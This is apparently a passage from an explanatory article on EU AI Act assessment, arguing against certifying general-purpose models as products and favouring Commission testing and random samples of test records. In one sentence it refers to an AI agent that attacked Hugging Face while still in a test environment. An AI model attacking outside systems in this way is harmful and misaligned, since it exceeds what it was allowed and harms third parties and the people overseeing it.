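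The Commission is responsible for any third-party assessment that one of these systems needs before sale. It must entrust the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf and charge the provider. It can withdraw the task immediately from a body that does it badly, which might have helped in PIP's case. The rule will matter mostly for biometric systems. A model developer that sells its own CV screener would still assess it without a third party.

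### Should general-purpose models be assessed as products?

If 200 recruitment tools use the same model, 200 providers have to find out whether it marks down applicants with career gaps, and each knows less about the model than the company that supplies it. A single assessment of the model could be cheaper and more thorough. It would also reduce the AI Office's reliance on what companies say about themselves. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaign groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, complain that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results.

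That capacity is limited. Before the enforcement powers began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to the headline of Pisonero Hernández's article. Outside help is growing. The EU's cybersecurity agency is testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Cornelißen reports.

To certify a product, an assessor needs to know what it is for. Door-safety software in a lift has to stop the doors from closing on people, and an assessor can test that. But a general-purpose model might read German CVs well and Maltese ones badly, write decent poetry, and help a criminal break into a hospital's computers. A certificate that covered all of this would be vague, and recruitment companies might treat it as proof that the model is fair to applicants.

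Product assessment would also come too late. It takes place before sale, but the agent that attacked Hugging Face was still in a test environment, so an assessor who arrived shortly before release would have arrived after the attack. Models change often, and there are no cited standards to assess them against. Requiring a certificate for each new version could recreate the queue that followed the medical-device reforms, with even fewer qualified assessors.

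Certifying whole models therefore seems premature, but the complaint about self-declaration is sound. The Commission can address much of that complaint now by evaluating some models itself to investigate systemic risks and by requesting large random samples of test records instead of summaries.

An independent laboratory could test one version of a model on a narrow hiring task, such as extracting dates from CVs in six languages, and every company using that version could cite the report. Each company would still have to test its own screener, because its instructions to the model and its choice of cut-off can introduce errors that the laboratory's test would not detect.
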